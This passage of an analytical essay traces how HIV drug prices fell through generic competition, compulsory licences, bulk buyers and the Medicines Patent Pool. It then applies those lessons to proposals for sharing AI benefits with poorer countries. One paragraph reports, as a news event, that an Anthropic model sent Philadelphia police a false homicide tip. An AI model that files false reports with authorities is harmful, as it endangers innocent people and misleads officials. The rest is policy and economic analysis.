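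The companies withdrew on 19 April 2001 and agreed to pay the government's legal costs. They denied that public pressure was the reason. Thomas Cueni, who led the Swiss drug companies' association, told swissinfo that the health ministry would consult the industry on how to apply the law, although the law would not change. South Africa also promised to respect World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. But California Healthline's *Drug Companies Withdraw Lawsuit Against South Africa* notes that it had been promising that for years, and the industry had always said it wasn't enough. Public pressure is therefore the more convincing explanation, though the companies also had less to lose by withdrawing because their legal case was weak.

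The victory did not itself put anyone on treatment. CorpWatch's *South Africa* reports that the government had no plans to buy generics and that a broad programme for the country's 4.7 million people with HIV was still far off. The victory had a more lasting effect on the industry. Within a few years, according to Sismondo (2020) in *Access to Medicines, Access to Markets*, companies were systematically setting up access programmes to repair their image.

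### Doha and the compulsory licence

The WTO's intellectual property agreement, TRIPS, requires most member countries to grant twenty-year patents on medicines. It has always allowed compulsory licences, but poorer countries feared trade retaliation if they issued them. In November 2001, WTO ministers meeting in Doha declared that members "can and should" interpret the agreement to protect public health. The Doha Declaration made compulsory licences safer to issue and let the least developed countries delay medicine patents until at least 2016.

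According to 't Hoen and colleagues, more than 60 developing countries had used such flexibilities by 2011 to buy cheaper medicines on a large scale. Only 17 had issued compulsory licences or similar orders for government use. Many of the poorest authorised imports under the Doha waiver, which was enough as long as Indian factories could supply the medicines.

Brazil secured large price cuts on HIV drugs just by threatening to issue compulsory licences. At one point, three patented drugs had consumed 75% of its AIDS drug budget. According to *Evolution of Antiretroviral Drug Costs in Brazil*, the prices of several patented HIV drugs fell by more than half between 2001 and 2005, when the government was negotiating but had not yet issued a licence. The threat was credible because Brazil already made its own copies of unpatented HIV drugs, and in 2007 it issued a compulsory licence for Merck's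 efavirenz. *The case for compulsory licensing during COVID-19* reports that in other countries, too, publicly announcing such a threat sometimes brought a discount or a voluntary licence.

Thailand issued seven compulsory licences between 2006 and 2008. Three were for cancer drugs, and buying these from India saved it more than $140 million over five years, according to *Financing Strategies to Facilitate Access to High-Cost Anticancer Drugs*. India's cheap HIV drugs had needed no compulsory licence, but in 2012 the government issued one that let the local company Natco sell a copy of Bayer's cancer drug sorafenib for about 3% of Bayer's price. Silva Carvajal, Pínzon Zakzuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Implementation of the First Compulsory Licence in Colombia for a Medicine* that the price of the HIV drug dolutegravir fell from 410,000 pesos to 14,000. Their foundation defended that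 licence in court.

Single cases like these can mislead because prices might have fallen anyway. In *The Effects of Compulsory Licensing*, Martin‐Bassols, Serra‐Burriel and Vokinger (2026) compared prices and sales after 39 licences for HIV drugs in 11 countries with the trends in countries that issued none. Relative to those trends, prices fell by 0.19 standard deviations and sales rose by 0.21. Both effects are modest, since a standard deviation measures how widely values usually vary. Thailand issued 20 of the 39 licences. In the other countries, the estimated rise in sales was only 0.10 standard deviations, and the data are also consistent with no rise.

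The study probably underestimates the effect. Its sales data leave out central government tenders and donor programmes, which supply much of the treatment in poorer countries. And if a licence in Thailand pressures a company into cutting prices elsewhere, drugs also become cheaper in the comparison countries, which shrinks the measured difference.

### Large buyers

Even at low prices, someone had to pay for the drugs. The Global Fund awarded its first grants in April 2002, committing $616 million over two years to fight three diseases, and 21 countries planned to use part of the money for HIV drugs. The US President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR) followed in 2003. A manufacturer that kept its price high now risked losing very large orders.

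The buyers' own rules limited this pressure. According to *Intervening in global markets to improve access to HIV/AIDS treatment* (Waning, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), PEPFAR paid only for drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved, and it began buying generic three-in-one pills in 2006, two years after countries could buy them with Global Fund money. Generics rose from 15% of PEPFAR's purchases in 2005 to 89% in 2008, saving an estimated $323 million over the period.

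Waning, Kyle and colleagues also warn that big buyers can weaken competition later. In 2008, PEPFAR and UNITAID, an international fund that draws on airline ticket levies, together bought 77% of the tenofovir and 84% of the emtricitabine in the donor-funded market, and they often split their orders between two manufacturers. A manufacturer that wins no orders from them may leave the market.

### Competition, campaigns or goodwill

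Discounts from the originator companies had already closed about $9,000 of the $9,650 gap between the lowest usual price in 2000 and Cipla's offer by the time Cipla made it. But the companies were not acting on goodwill alone. WHO notes that public information about cheap local copies in Brazil and Thailand helped to prompt the talks behind the discount scheme. Cipla's offer lowered the price by only another $650, but that nearly tripled the number of people a fixed budget could treat.

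*What Do Drug Monopolies Cost Consumers in Developing Countries?* (Hellerstein, 2011) gives the clearest estimate of how competition affected prices. Hellerstein compared import prices from 2000 to 2003 in five African countries that had few or no generics with prices in Brazil, India, Thailand and Cameroon, where generics were widely available. Average prices were almost the same, at 69 cents a capsule in the first group and 65 cents in the second, although people in the second group had about five times the income. After adjusting for income, she found that monopoly added 50 cents a capsule, or $365 a year for each drug at two capsules a day. Her estimate can't separate the effect of competition from that of politics, however, because some of the countries with generics had also bargained with originators by threatening to copy their drugs.

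Later data show the limits of competition. Sagaon-Teyssier, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Affordability of adult HIV/AIDS treatment in developing countries*, studied 64,423 purchases between 2003 and 2015. Average annual prices fell by 69% for generics, from $300, and by 52% for originators' drugs, from $862. Each extra supplier of a drug was associated with originator prices about 3% lower but generic prices 2.6% higher. The researchers suspect that the few Indian companies in the market were charging each region as much as it would pay, or had reached some understanding with one another.

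Cheap Indian supply was not enough to bring prices down everywhere after Cipla made its offer. *Medicines and vaccines for the world's poorest* reports that in the year from May 2001, the cost of another common drug combination fell from $12,569 to $1,484 in Haiti, but only from $6,251 to $5,583 in El Salvador, and it barely changed from $3,914 in Mexico. Governments also had to let generics in or bargain hard, and campaigners pushed them to do so.

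Campaigns and falling prices reinforced each other. Kapstein and Busby (2011), in *Making Markets for Merit Goods*, argue that lower prices made the activists' case much easier to win, and they credit those prices to both generic competition and originators' discounts, alongside growing aid. Waning and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to generic competition but also credit activists, governments and foundations. No study estimates how much each cause contributed. Most likely, competition did the most to bring prices down from about $1,000 to $74, and campaigns secured the legal freedom and money that competition needed.

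The industry can fairly reply that its discounts were real and reached the right countries. Kubo and Yamane, in *Determinants of antiretroviral prices*, found that originators charged the poorest countries about $1.30 less per daily dose, or roughly $475 a year, while generic companies gave them no discount. They also found that originators' prices were lower where patents existed, although Borrell (2007) found the opposite. Some companies gave products away, as Boehringer Ingelheim did with nevirapine to prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies.

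The industry's best argument is that research needs incentives, since Cipla could copy only what other companies had already invented. HIV was a favourable case for generics because patients in rich countries were paying for the research. Whether compulsory licences discourage new research is unclear, and Martin‐Bassols and colleagues describe the evidence as scarce. But patents alone do little to encourage research into diseases that mainly affect the poor. Of 1,556 new drugs that companies brought to market between 1975 and 2004, only 20 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis.

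### What AI companies stand to lose

Open-weight models are AI's closest equivalent to generic drugs. The best of them trail the leading closed models by some months, and any company with enough computing power can run one and sell access to it. Competition among these companies pushes the price towards the cost of running the model. A frontier AI developer that keeps its prices high risks losing customers who don't need the newest model.

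The comparison between generic drugs and open-weight models has limits. Cipla sold the same drugs as the originators at about a third of the price, while an open-weight model is a different product and usually a less capable one. WHO inspected generic manufacturers and published a list of those it approved, but a health ministry choosing an open-weight model would have to do much of that checking itself. The supply of open-weight models also depends on developers continuing to release them. If they stopped, the old models would remain available but would soon be out of date. Cheap alternatives put pressure on prices but give Anthropic no reason to pay money out of its public benefit fund, and by cutting profits they may leave less to share.

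AI has no equivalent of the compulsory licence. Thailand did not need patent holders' help to buy copies of their cancer drugs, because Indian companies already knew how to make them. But overriding a patent on a closed AI model would not give a government the trained parameters.

A government would instead need a law that ordered the developer to hand over the parameters or to serve certain users at a set price. Either order would work only against a company with staff, computers or substantial sales within that government's reach. Malawi could ban a Californian developer, but the ban would barely affect the developer's revenue and Malawians would lose the service. Countries that host large data centres have more leverage because they could make the building permit conditional on reserving some computing power for local use. A company ordered to hand over parameters could also object that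 they might be stolen or misused.

Government purchasing is more practical because the only power a buyer needs over the company is the freedom to buy elsewhere. A ministry or donor could refuse to sign a contract unless it included, say, five years of access for public schools at a fixed price. But the Global Fund and PEPFAR got their lowest prices from Indian manufacturers that badly wanted the business, and no buyer pools poorer countries' demand for AI on a similar scale. A fund that did so might get better terms from companies hosting open-weight models than from frontier developers, whose main customers are elsewhere.

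A company has a reason to care about its reputation when it is about to list on the stock market. Pollard and Grantham-Philips observed that AI developers, including Anthropic, were outlining plans to share their wealth just as they prepared to sell shares to the public. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that a planned listing can prompt a pledge. Once the company has investors' money, that pressure eases. Campaigners who want binding terms from a developer that hasn't yet listed would do well to ask for them before the sale.

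Public ownership would give people a share of the profits without having to wait for the company to be generous. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, describe several versions of the idea:

- **A government stake.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has floated giving the US government 5% of the company through a national investment fund. It could pay returns directly to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil wealth. The idea is close to the "Public Wealth Fund" that OpenAI proposed in April 2026, but it remains preliminary and would probably need approval from Congress.
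- **Shares for individuals.** After Anthropic announced its fund, Elon Musk urged the company to give shares directly to the public. He then promised every American child a share of his own company, SpaceX, in 2027, at a cost of about $10.5 billion, but did not explain how it would work.
- **Shares in children's savings accounts.** SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, and her husband pledged about $320 million in shares to 2 million children, or $160 each, through tax-advantaged government accounts.

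A stake already transferred would be much harder to take back than a promise. But a holder of 5% can't dictate how a company treats poorer countries, and a government that profits from high AI prices has less reason to force them down. All three versions would benefit Americans, so a fund for low- and middle-income countries would need its own shares, and nobody in VandeHei and Allen's account proposes such a fund.

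AI companies' plans to regulate themselves resemble the drug companies' discount scheme of 2000, because in both cases the companies offered terms before anyone imposed them. The leaders of Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House safety commitments of September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development*. A company could fully keep those commitments without sharing any benefits. VandeHei and Allen call the arrangement voluntary and find no consensus on how the industry should redistribute its wealth.

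The White House was firmer after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide. The administration said that reporting such incidents and repairing the harm was "not optional". A failure to share benefits rarely produces such an embarrassing event. Campaigners in South Africa could point to people who were dying because they lacked a particular pill with a known price, but it is much harder to identify someone harmed by the lack of an AI service.

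Unlike Malawi, the new US Congress, which first meets in January 2027, could tax American developers, attach conditions to federal contracts or require companies to report on their pledges. It would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Its members also answer to American voters, who may well prefer to spend the money at home. But Congress has funded HIV treatment abroad through PEPFAR, which it approved in 2003, after generic competition had cut the price of a year's treatment to a few hundred dollars.

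## Licensing pools

After India began granting patents on medicines in 2005, its manufacturers needed permission to copy many of the newer HIV drugs. A patent holder can give permission through a voluntary licence, which lets another company make and sell its product on agreed terms. But a patent holder that licenses directly usually negotiates with each manufacturer in private and has most of the bargaining power. In 2010 UNITAID set up the Medicines Patent Pool to bargain for terms that serve public health. The pool is a non-profit foundation in Geneva that owns no patents and makes no drugs. It persuades patent holders to license their products to it, then passes the rights on to generic manufacturers. The pool's *MPP Strategy 2026-2030* sets a budget of 12 million Swiss francs a year.

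### How the pool works

In May 2026 the pool licensed baloxavir, a flu drug from the Swiss company Roche, for use in 129 countries. The pool had put the drug on its priority list in 2024, after weighing medical need and patent barriers. Flu causes an estimated 290,000 to 650,000 respiratory deaths a year, and a single-dose treatment is easy to stockpile. Roche's main patents expire between 2030 and 2036, and secondary patents could keep copies out of several poorer countries until 2039.

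Negotiations began in 2025. Before the pool signs a licence, a group of advisers checks whether the terms meet its statutes and offer enough beyond what would happen without the licence. On 27 April, the advisers reported that the terms met both tests (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026). The board agreed two days later, according to the *Chair's Summary* (Medicines Patent Pool, 2026), and the two sides signed on 8 May. Talks can go faster if the owner is in a hurry. Pfizer agreed a licence for its Covid drug Paxlovid in ten weeks, the pool's director recalled in a message (Medicines Patent Pool, 2025).

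The pool publishes its licences, although the industry keeps most such contracts confidential. It then invites manufacturers to apply. It received 167 applications for Paxlovid and chose among them in under two months. Baloxavir applicants must show that they can make the drug to the required standard and supply it widely, though local and regional manufacturers need only show the potential to do so. Roche can reject an applicant only on those criteria.

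A patent rarely contains everything a factory needs, so Roche must also share know-how. The Medicines Patent Pool's summary of the terms, *Baloxavir marboxil*, lists the formula, manufacturing methods, stability data, testing methods and a discussion of impurities. *MPP–Roche Voluntary Licence* (Menghaney and Baker, 2026) reports that Roche will also give each manufacturer up to 650 tablets to compare with its own. Roche has also waived its exclusive rights over trial data. In some countries, those rights could have delayed generics even without a patent.

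Each manufacturer must meet the standards of WHO or a strict national regulator and apply for its first approval within 36 months. Once it starts selling, it has ten working days after each quarter to report its sales to the pool by product, country, month and buyer, and calculate the royalties it owes Roche. The pool and Roche can each send an accountant to inspect its records. A manufacturer that has underpaid owes the shortfall, interest and the cost of the inspection.

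### The clauses that matter

In July 2026 the American company Merck licensed alimatravir, an experimental monthly pill to prevent HIV infection, directly rather than through a pool. The licences went to four manufacturers with sites in India and three in sub-Saharan Africa, as Access to Medicine Foundation's *Merck & Co. commits to broadening access to HIV prevention in LMICs* (2026) describes. The table compares Merck's *Sample License Agreement* (2026) with Medicines Patent Pool's *Licence Agreement* (2026), which baloxavir manufacturers sign.

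| Clause | Baloxavir, through the pool | Alimatravir, directly from Merck |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 129 countries, plus anywhere the sale would infringe no Roche patent | 129 countries |
| Factories | Anywhere in the world | At a named site within the territory |
| Royalty | None in low-income countries, 5% in lower-middle-income, 10% in upper-middle-income | None |
| Quality | WHO or strict-regulator standards | WHO or US standards, with deadlines to apply for both approvals |
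| Reports | Quarterly, to the pool | Quarterly, to Merck |
| Termination | By the pool, for uncorrected or repeated breaches; by the manufacturer, on 30 days' notice | By Merck, for reasons that include harm to its business reputation |
| Patent challenge | No restriction | Merck can end the licence at once |
| Compulsory licences | Manufacturers may supply under them | Not mentioned |

Under the royalty clause, a manufacturer that sells $1 million of baloxavir in Malawi, a low-income country, owes nothing. On the same sales, it would owe at most $50,000 in a lower-middle-income country and $100,000 in an upper-middle-income one, and only where a patent applies. Menghaney and Baker count granted patents in 16 of the 129 countries. India is one of the 16, so an Indian factory needs the licence even to supply a country where Roche has no patent.

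As an auditable obligation, the baloxavir licence is strong on evidence, checking and consequences but weak on quantity. Manufacturers must use their "best endeavours to maximise access", but they do not have to supply a particular number of treatments. The nearest thing to a target is a clause that lets the pool drop a manufacturer that falls well short of the projections in its application. Dropping it would punish the company but also leave patients with one fewer supplier. Roche can enforce the contract even though the pool signs it, but a health ministry that receives no pills cannot.

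If WHO declares an international flu emergency, the licence also requires Roche to negotiate in good faith to remove barriers such as royalties and territorial limits. Menghaney and Baker would have preferred the licence to remove these barriers automatically, because negotiations can take too long during an outbreak.

### What the pool has achieved

The Medicines Patent Pool reports that manufacturers had supplied 62 billion doses to 148 countries under its licences by the end of 2025. Much of this treatment would have reached patients anyway, for example because some patent holders already licensed manufacturers directly. The pool therefore estimates what would have happened without it, using a method it describes as peer-reviewed, and counts only the difference as its own effect.

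| 2010–2025 | All supply under the pool's licences | Extra because of the pool | Share that was extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-years of treatment | 168 million | 6.7 million | 4.0% |
| Deaths averted | 2.2 million | 62,000 | 2.8% |
| Years of healthy life saved | 51 million | 1.4 million | 2.7% |

The smaller numbers are still impressive for such a cheap organisation. The pool estimates the savings to buyers at $2.6 billion, which is more than ten times its costs even if it spent 12 million francs in each of its first 15 years. But all these estimates are the pool's own, and they depend on its assumptions about what would have happened without it.

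In *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, Galasso and Schankerman (2020) followed 173 products in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. They compared the change in licensing after a drug entered the Medicines Patent Pool in a given country with the change for drugs and countries outside the pool. Entry made it more than five times as likely that at least one generic company held a licence.

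The two economists tested whether the effect arose because the pool had picked drugs that manufacturers already wanted. They compared the pool's drugs with those it had tried and failed to obtain, and found a similar effect. They found it again when they compared countries just above and just below the income level at which patent holders tend to refuse to license.

Licences did not always lead to sales. In the countries for which Galasso and Schankerman had sales data, none of them in sub-Saharan Africa, drugs in the pool were more than seven times as likely to be licensed but only 40% more likely to be launched by a licensed manufacturer. The pool's licences cover many countries, so a manufacturer that wants to sell in Vietnam also acquires rights in places where it never plans to launch. The original companies also became less active in countries that the pool covered. The published version,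 *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024), reports the same gap between licences and sales.

Wang (2021), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, used a similar before-and-after comparison and found benefits far above the pool's operating costs. In an article about the research for The Conversation, *Pharma's expensive gaming of the drug patent system is successfully countered*, she reports a 7% increase in the generic share of drugs supplied. She found no sign that the pool discouraged research. Companies outside the pool ran more trials combining its drugs with others, while patent holders that had joined shifted towards new compounds.

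Delivery can also be slow. Novartis licensed the leukaemia drug nilotinib to the pool in 2022. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had supplied three countries with enough capsules to treat about 800 patients for a year.

### When several owners hold the pieces

Despite its name, the pool has mostly passed licences on to manufacturers one product at a time. Its director wrote in December 2025 that patent pooling "has not, in practice, been a big part of our work". A true patent pool combines the patents a manufacturer needs, perhaps from several owners, into one package at one price. The pool is moving towards this as it takes on vaccines and biological drugs, which often involve more patents and owners than a simple pill.

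Versaevel, Billette de Villemeur and Dequiedt (2026) modelled such bundling with a pool that sets royalties as low as it can while ensuring that each owner earns at least as much as it would by licensing alone. In the model, pooling lowers royalties because owners who license separately ignore how their own royalties reduce one another's sales.

Suppose two companies each own a patent that a vaccine needs. Buyers would take 12 million doses with no royalty, and 1 million fewer for each dollar of royalty per dose. If each owner sets its own royalty to maximise its income, each charges $4. The total is $8, buyers take 4 million doses, and each owner earns $16 million. If a pool charged a single royalty of $4 instead, buyers would take 8 million doses, twice as many, and each owner would still earn $16 million. With three owners, a pool could cut the total royalty from $9 to $3 and triple sales,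 again without reducing any owner's income.

Versaevel and colleagues likewise find that buyers gain more than proportionally as ownership becomes more fragmented. But this prediction is about complex products, so the pool's record with HIV pills neither supports nor undermines it.

### Criticisms and replies

Campaigners object to voluntary licences mainly because the patent holder decides who is left out. Make Medicines Affordable's *Alimatravir Should Cost $3 a Year* (2026), a statement from a coalition of patient and community groups, criticises Merck for excluding eleven Latin American countries, some of which had hosted clinical trials. One of the eleven, Brazil, had about 55,000 new HIV infections in 2024. The $3 in the title is what Andrew Hill of the University of Liverpool and colleagues estimated a year's supply would cost to make.

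Baloxavir's list also has 129 countries, but it includes Brazil, Mexico, Argentina and Colombia. A company that promised only "129 countries" could therefore leave out some of the largest middle-income markets and still keep its promise. Roche may have included them partly because it can collect a 10% royalty on sales in upper-middle-income countries, while Merck collects no royalties anywhere. Roche still left out China, where it holds a patent, and the pool's advisers want it to reconsider.

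The coalition also objects that Merck can end the licence of any manufacturer that challenges its patents. Such challenges can lower prices sharply. In 2013 India's Supreme Court refused Novartis a patent on the cancer drug Glivec, and Wang reports that the price of a month's treatment fell from about $2,200 to $88. A similar clause first appeared in one of the pool's own licences in 2021, for Merck's Covid drug molnupiravir. Medicines Law & Policy's *Medicines Patent Pool signs first Covid-19 licence agreement with Merck Sharp Dohme* (2021) attributed the clause to the organisations from which Merck had licensed the drug, and the contract text that KEI quotes gives the same explanation. Merck's alimatravir licence includes the clause without that explanation.

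The coalition overstates some of its other charges. Merck's licence can't prevent countries from using compulsory licences, as the coalition claims it does, because a contract between Merck and a manufacturer doesn't bind governments. Merck also lets manufacturers do anything that doesn't infringe its patents or other rights. Still, unlike Roche's explicit wording, Merck's ban on selling outside the territory makes no clear exception for compulsory licences, and the coalition reports that none of the seven manufacturers will risk supplying an excluded country.

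Merck can also require manufacturers to supply it with pills at cost plus a negotiated markup. The coalition infers that Merck intends to resell them at much higher prices. The licence would allow this but doesn't prove that Merck intends it.

Merck's defenders can point out that it planned access early. Results from its final trials aren't due until 2027, whereas companies planned access to earlier long-acting HIV prevention drugs only after approval, as i-Base notes. This is also the first time an initial HIV licence has included manufacturers in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Fierce Pharma's *Merck stages expanded access to monthly HIV PrEP pill ahead of approval*. The head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention welcomed the manufacturers' early involvement.

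Manufacturers have also had doubts about the pool. Scrip's *Cipla unhappy with certain Patent Pool conditions* reported that Cipla expressed reservations about key terms soon after the pool signed its first agreement with the American company Gilead in 2011. The pool has since worked with 93 manufacturing partners in 24 countries, so many companies find its terms acceptable, though they may have had no better offer.

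The pool's most serious limitation is that it needs the owner's consent. Its first target list, in 2010, contained about 80 products. It opened negotiations over all of them, but Galasso and Schankerman report that fewer than half ended up in the pool.

### What an AI pool would license

An AI pool could pass on several different things, and each would need a different kind of organisation in the manufacturer's role.

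| What the developer licenses | Who would play the manufacturer | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, the trained parameters of a model | Regional cloud providers with their own computers | Hosts can compete, and the developer can't switch the model off | Nobody can reliably recall a leaked copy |
| Hosted access | Local companies that build services on the developer's system | Users can have the newest model, with its safeguards | The developer controls supply and can withdraw it |
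| Fine-tuning rights, meaning permission to train a model further | Universities and language institutes | Better results in local languages and clinics | Further training can weaken safeguards |
| Know-how, such as testing and training methods | Universities and public laboratories | Skills that outlast any one model | Developers guard their training methods closely |

Licensing a model's weights is the closest equivalent to licensing a medicine. Cloud providers in Nairobi, Dakar and Johannesburg could run the same model and compete for customers, much as generic manufacturers do. With hosted access, the developer runs the model and sets its price, so local companies can compete only on what they add to it. A pool that obtained only hosted access would be more like a bulk buyer than like the Medicines Patent Pool.

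Permission alone wouldn't be enough in either case. A clinic may consult an AI model thousands of times a year, and someone has to pay for each answer, so the pool would need a donor or government buyer from the start.

Bundling could help when a service needs parts from several owners. A service that gives spoken health advice in Wolof might combine one company's speech recognition, another's language model and a university's medical recordings. If each owner charged separately, the total could be too high for the same reason as in the vaccine example. But if one developer supplies a model that does everything, there is little to bundle.

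The baloxavir terms on improvements would be a poor fit for AI. A manufacturer that finds a better way to make the drug must let Roche use it free, permanently and worldwide. If an AI licence copied this clause, a university in Dakar that spent years collecting Wolof recordings and adapting a model might have to hand over the results to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A fairer clause would let the university keep control of its data and adaptations and charge the developer for using them.

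An AI licence would also need a shorter timetable than the baloxavir licence, which gives manufacturers 36 months just to apply for approval. The AI licence should cover a series of models and set a deadline for passing on each new version.

AI developers would be harder to persuade than drug companies were. The Medicines Patent Pool can offer patent holders royalties and goodwill in countries where they would otherwise sell little. An AI developer can already reach those countries over the internet, and no government can threaten it with an effective compulsory licence. A new pool might do better to start with universities and public funders, which can require access terms before anyone builds the product. The Medicines Patent Pool already does this for early-stage research and aims for 20 to 25 such commitments by 2030.

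### Reports that would make delivery checkable

The gap that Galasso and Schankerman found between licences and launches is a warning against judging an AI pool by the number of agreements it signs or countries it covers. The pool would need reports on the service itself. Baloxavir's sales report, with its breakdown by product, country, month and buyer, is a good starting point. An AI version could require each host to report:

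- the model version in use, and the date when paying customers first had it;
- the number of active users and completed requests, by country, month and customer;
- the price that each customer paid;
- the hours when the service was down, and the number of requests that it refused or passed to a weaker model;
- the results of an agreed test in each language that the licence covers.

With hosted access, the developer and the local company would each hold records of the same requests, which an auditor could compare. If the local company claimed a million requests and the developer had logged 200,000, the company would have to explain the difference. If a cloud provider ran the weights itself, the auditor would need access to that provider's logs and invoices. Neither arrangement requires anyone to publish what patients typed.

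Baloxavir manufacturers' quarterly reports are confidential, although the Medicines Patent Pool publishes information on the supply of its products. An AI licence should require country totals to be published by a fixed date. Most of the deadlines and penalties in the baloxavir contract fall on manufacturers, because Roche's main job is to permit and assist production. A developer that hosts its own model controls the supply, so the licence should also require it to provide a minimum amount of use, supply new versions within a set time and give long notice before withdrawing the service.

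### Models too dangerous to hand over

The main objection to an AI pool is the risk of misuse. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. These organisations were to use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

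Anthropic's concern was therefore reasonable, and a pool that gave the weights to dozens of cloud providers would have multiplied the chances of theft. But the case for withholding weights is much stronger than that for withholding all access. On 9 June, about two months after the restriction, Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

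Hosted access of this kind is the best option for the most capable models because the developer keeps the weights, can screen requests and can cut off a customer who misuses the service. But safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. A hospital's security team in Lusaka may need to make the kind of request that the developer diverts, so the pool would need a way to vouch for such users. Otherwise, the developer alone would decide which countries' defenders got the full model.

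Under delayed release, a developer would give the pool a model's weights after, say, a year. The delay gives software companies time to fix flaws that the model could exploit, though the model remains just as capable. It does less to reduce biological risks, because people's vulnerability to disease can't be patched like software. The delay also reduces the licence's value, because open-weight models may have caught up by the time the pool receives the weights, and hosts can use those models without the pool. A fixed delay is therefore most useful for models with no good open equivalent, such as one trained on medical data that only its developer holds.

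Users often need only a less capable model. A model that translates clinic leaflets or identifies crop diseases doesn't need to be able to carry out cyberattacks, and a smaller one also costs less to run. Developers could release the weights of such models with much less risk, though they would have to check that further training couldn't easily restore the dangerous abilities. The danger for users is that developers could cite safety to justify releasing second-rate models. The licence could guard against this by setting a minimum score on the task itself. For instance, it could require the model to translate medical advice into Chichewa nearly as well as the developer's best commercial product.

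These approaches work better together. A pool could obtain hosted access to a developer's current model along with the weights of a smaller one, so that a clinic would still have a working tool if the developer withdrew the service. The licence could let the developer hold back a model on safety grounds, but only if it gave its reasons to independent security experts. They would see the test results in confidence and publish their decision. Each exemption should expire after a few months unless the experts renew it. Under a three-month limit, an exemption for Mythos Preview would have come up for review in July 2026, when Anthropic was already selling access to a model of the same class.

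## Lower prices for poorer countries

A company that won't license its product can still sell it more cheaply in poorer countries. Tiered pricing is a standing policy of charging richer countries more than poorer ones for the same product. *A win-win solution* (Moon, Jambert and colleagues, 2011) contrasts this with "equity pricing", which starts from what patients can afford. A drug that costs $10,000 in the United States and $5,000 in Malawi has a tiered price, but almost nobody in Malawi can afford it.

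Companies also donate products, offer discounts and sell at cost. A company that donates a product usually chooses how much to give and for how long. A discount applies to a particular buyer or for a limited time, and it needn't depend on income. At-cost supply bases the price on what the company spends on the product, so an outsider can check it only by examining the company's costs.

### The pricing rule

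Danzon and Towse (2003), in *Differential Pricing for Pharmaceuticals*, set out the economic case for tiers. Their rule for the price in each market is:

(p − c)/p = k/e

Here p is the price and c is the marginal cost. The sensitivity of demand to price, e, is the percentage of sales a company loses when it raises the price by 1%. The constant k is the same in every market and sets the overall level of profit. The left-hand side is the share of the price that is markup.

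Suppose a pill costs $2 to make and k is 1, as it is for a company that maximises profit. In a rich country where e is 1.25, the markup is 80% of the price, so the pill sells for $10. In a poor country where e is 4, the markup is 25% of the price, so the pill sells for about $2.67. The company gains nothing by changing the $10 price. If it sells 100 pills at that price, a 1% increase brings in another 10 cents a pill, or about $10 in all, but it also loses 1.25 sales that each earned $8, which comes to $10.

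A government that wanted companies to earn just enough to pay for research would prefer a lower k. If k were 0.5, the prices would be $3.33 and $2.29. Both markups would be smaller, but buyers who react less to price would still pay the larger one. Danzon and Towse use this to argue that a company pursuing its own profit will choose roughly the right pattern of prices, and that competition from similar drugs should limit its overall profit. They cite a simulation in which charging each country its own price, instead of one world price, increased access to medicines four- to sevenfold.

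But the rule bases prices on how buyers react to them, not on how poor the buyers are. In a very unequal country, a company may earn most by charging a high price that only a rich minority can afford. Moon and colleagues cite a 2002 study of 13 countries in which more unequal countries had higher medicine prices, while average income had no significant effect.

### How resale breaks the scheme

If the pill costs $2.67 in one country and $10 in another, a trader can buy it in the first and sell it in the second for $9, and the company loses a $10 sale. A health ministry in the rich country can cause a similar loss by refusing to pay more than the lowest price charged abroad. Danzon and Towse thought this practice, known as external referencing, was probably the biggest obstacle to low prices in poor countries.

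A company that can't keep its markets separate will tend to charge one price, based on the average of the two values of e, weighted by sales. If the rich country buys 90% of the pills, the average is 1.525 and the single price is about $5.81. Patients in the rich country then save $4.19 a pill, while patients in the poor country pay more than twice as much as before or go without.

Companies and governments have tried several barriers to stop cheap medicines from being resold in richer markets. A 2003 European Union scheme covered medicines for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria in 76 countries. It banned their re-import into Europe and gave the cheap versions a logo and a different appearance so that customs officers could spot them. GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) sold the same pneumonia vaccine in two-dose vials to Gavi, which buys for the poorest countries, and in single-dose vials to Latin America.

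Danzon and Towse preferred secret rebates. Wholesalers everywhere would pay the same price, and the company would refund part of it directly to the buyer in a poorer country. Nobody could then resell the cheap product or cite its price. An independent auditor could reassure the public that the rebates were real. But a ministry negotiating for the first time couldn't see what its neighbours pay.

### Tiered prices and generic prices

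*A win-win solution* was written partly by people who worked for Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which campaigns for generic competition, but much of its evidence is simple price comparison. It cites a review of more than 7,000 purchases of HIV medicines by developing countries between 2002 and 2007. For 15 of the 18 drugs, the tiered price was 23% to 498% higher than the generic price. In a separate comparison of 30 products with published prices, the generic was cheaper for 27.

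In 2002 Abbott set a price of $500 a year for its HIV drug lopinavir/ritonavir in African and least developed countries. No generic was cheaper for the next seven years, so the lower price did help. But Abbott didn't reduce it further until a generic appeared at $470 in August 2009, when it cut the price to $440 within weeks. Moon and colleagues suspect that the low price had discouraged competitors from entering the market.

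Countries outside the lowest tier paid much more. Honduras paid $7,775 in 2006, about six times as much as Brazil, although its income per person was a quarter of Brazil's. That year, under pressure from campaigners, Abbott offered 40 excluded countries a price of $2,200. It cut this to $1,000 after Thailand issued a compulsory licence in January 2007.

Vaccines show a similar squeeze on middle-income countries. Moon and colleagues give these prices for GSK's pneumonia vaccine in about 2010:

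| Buyer | Price per dose |
|---|---|
| Gavi, for up to 72 developing countries | $7 for the first fifth of the doses, then $3.50 |
| Brazil | $16 at first, falling to $7 |
| Latin American countries buying together | $14.85 |
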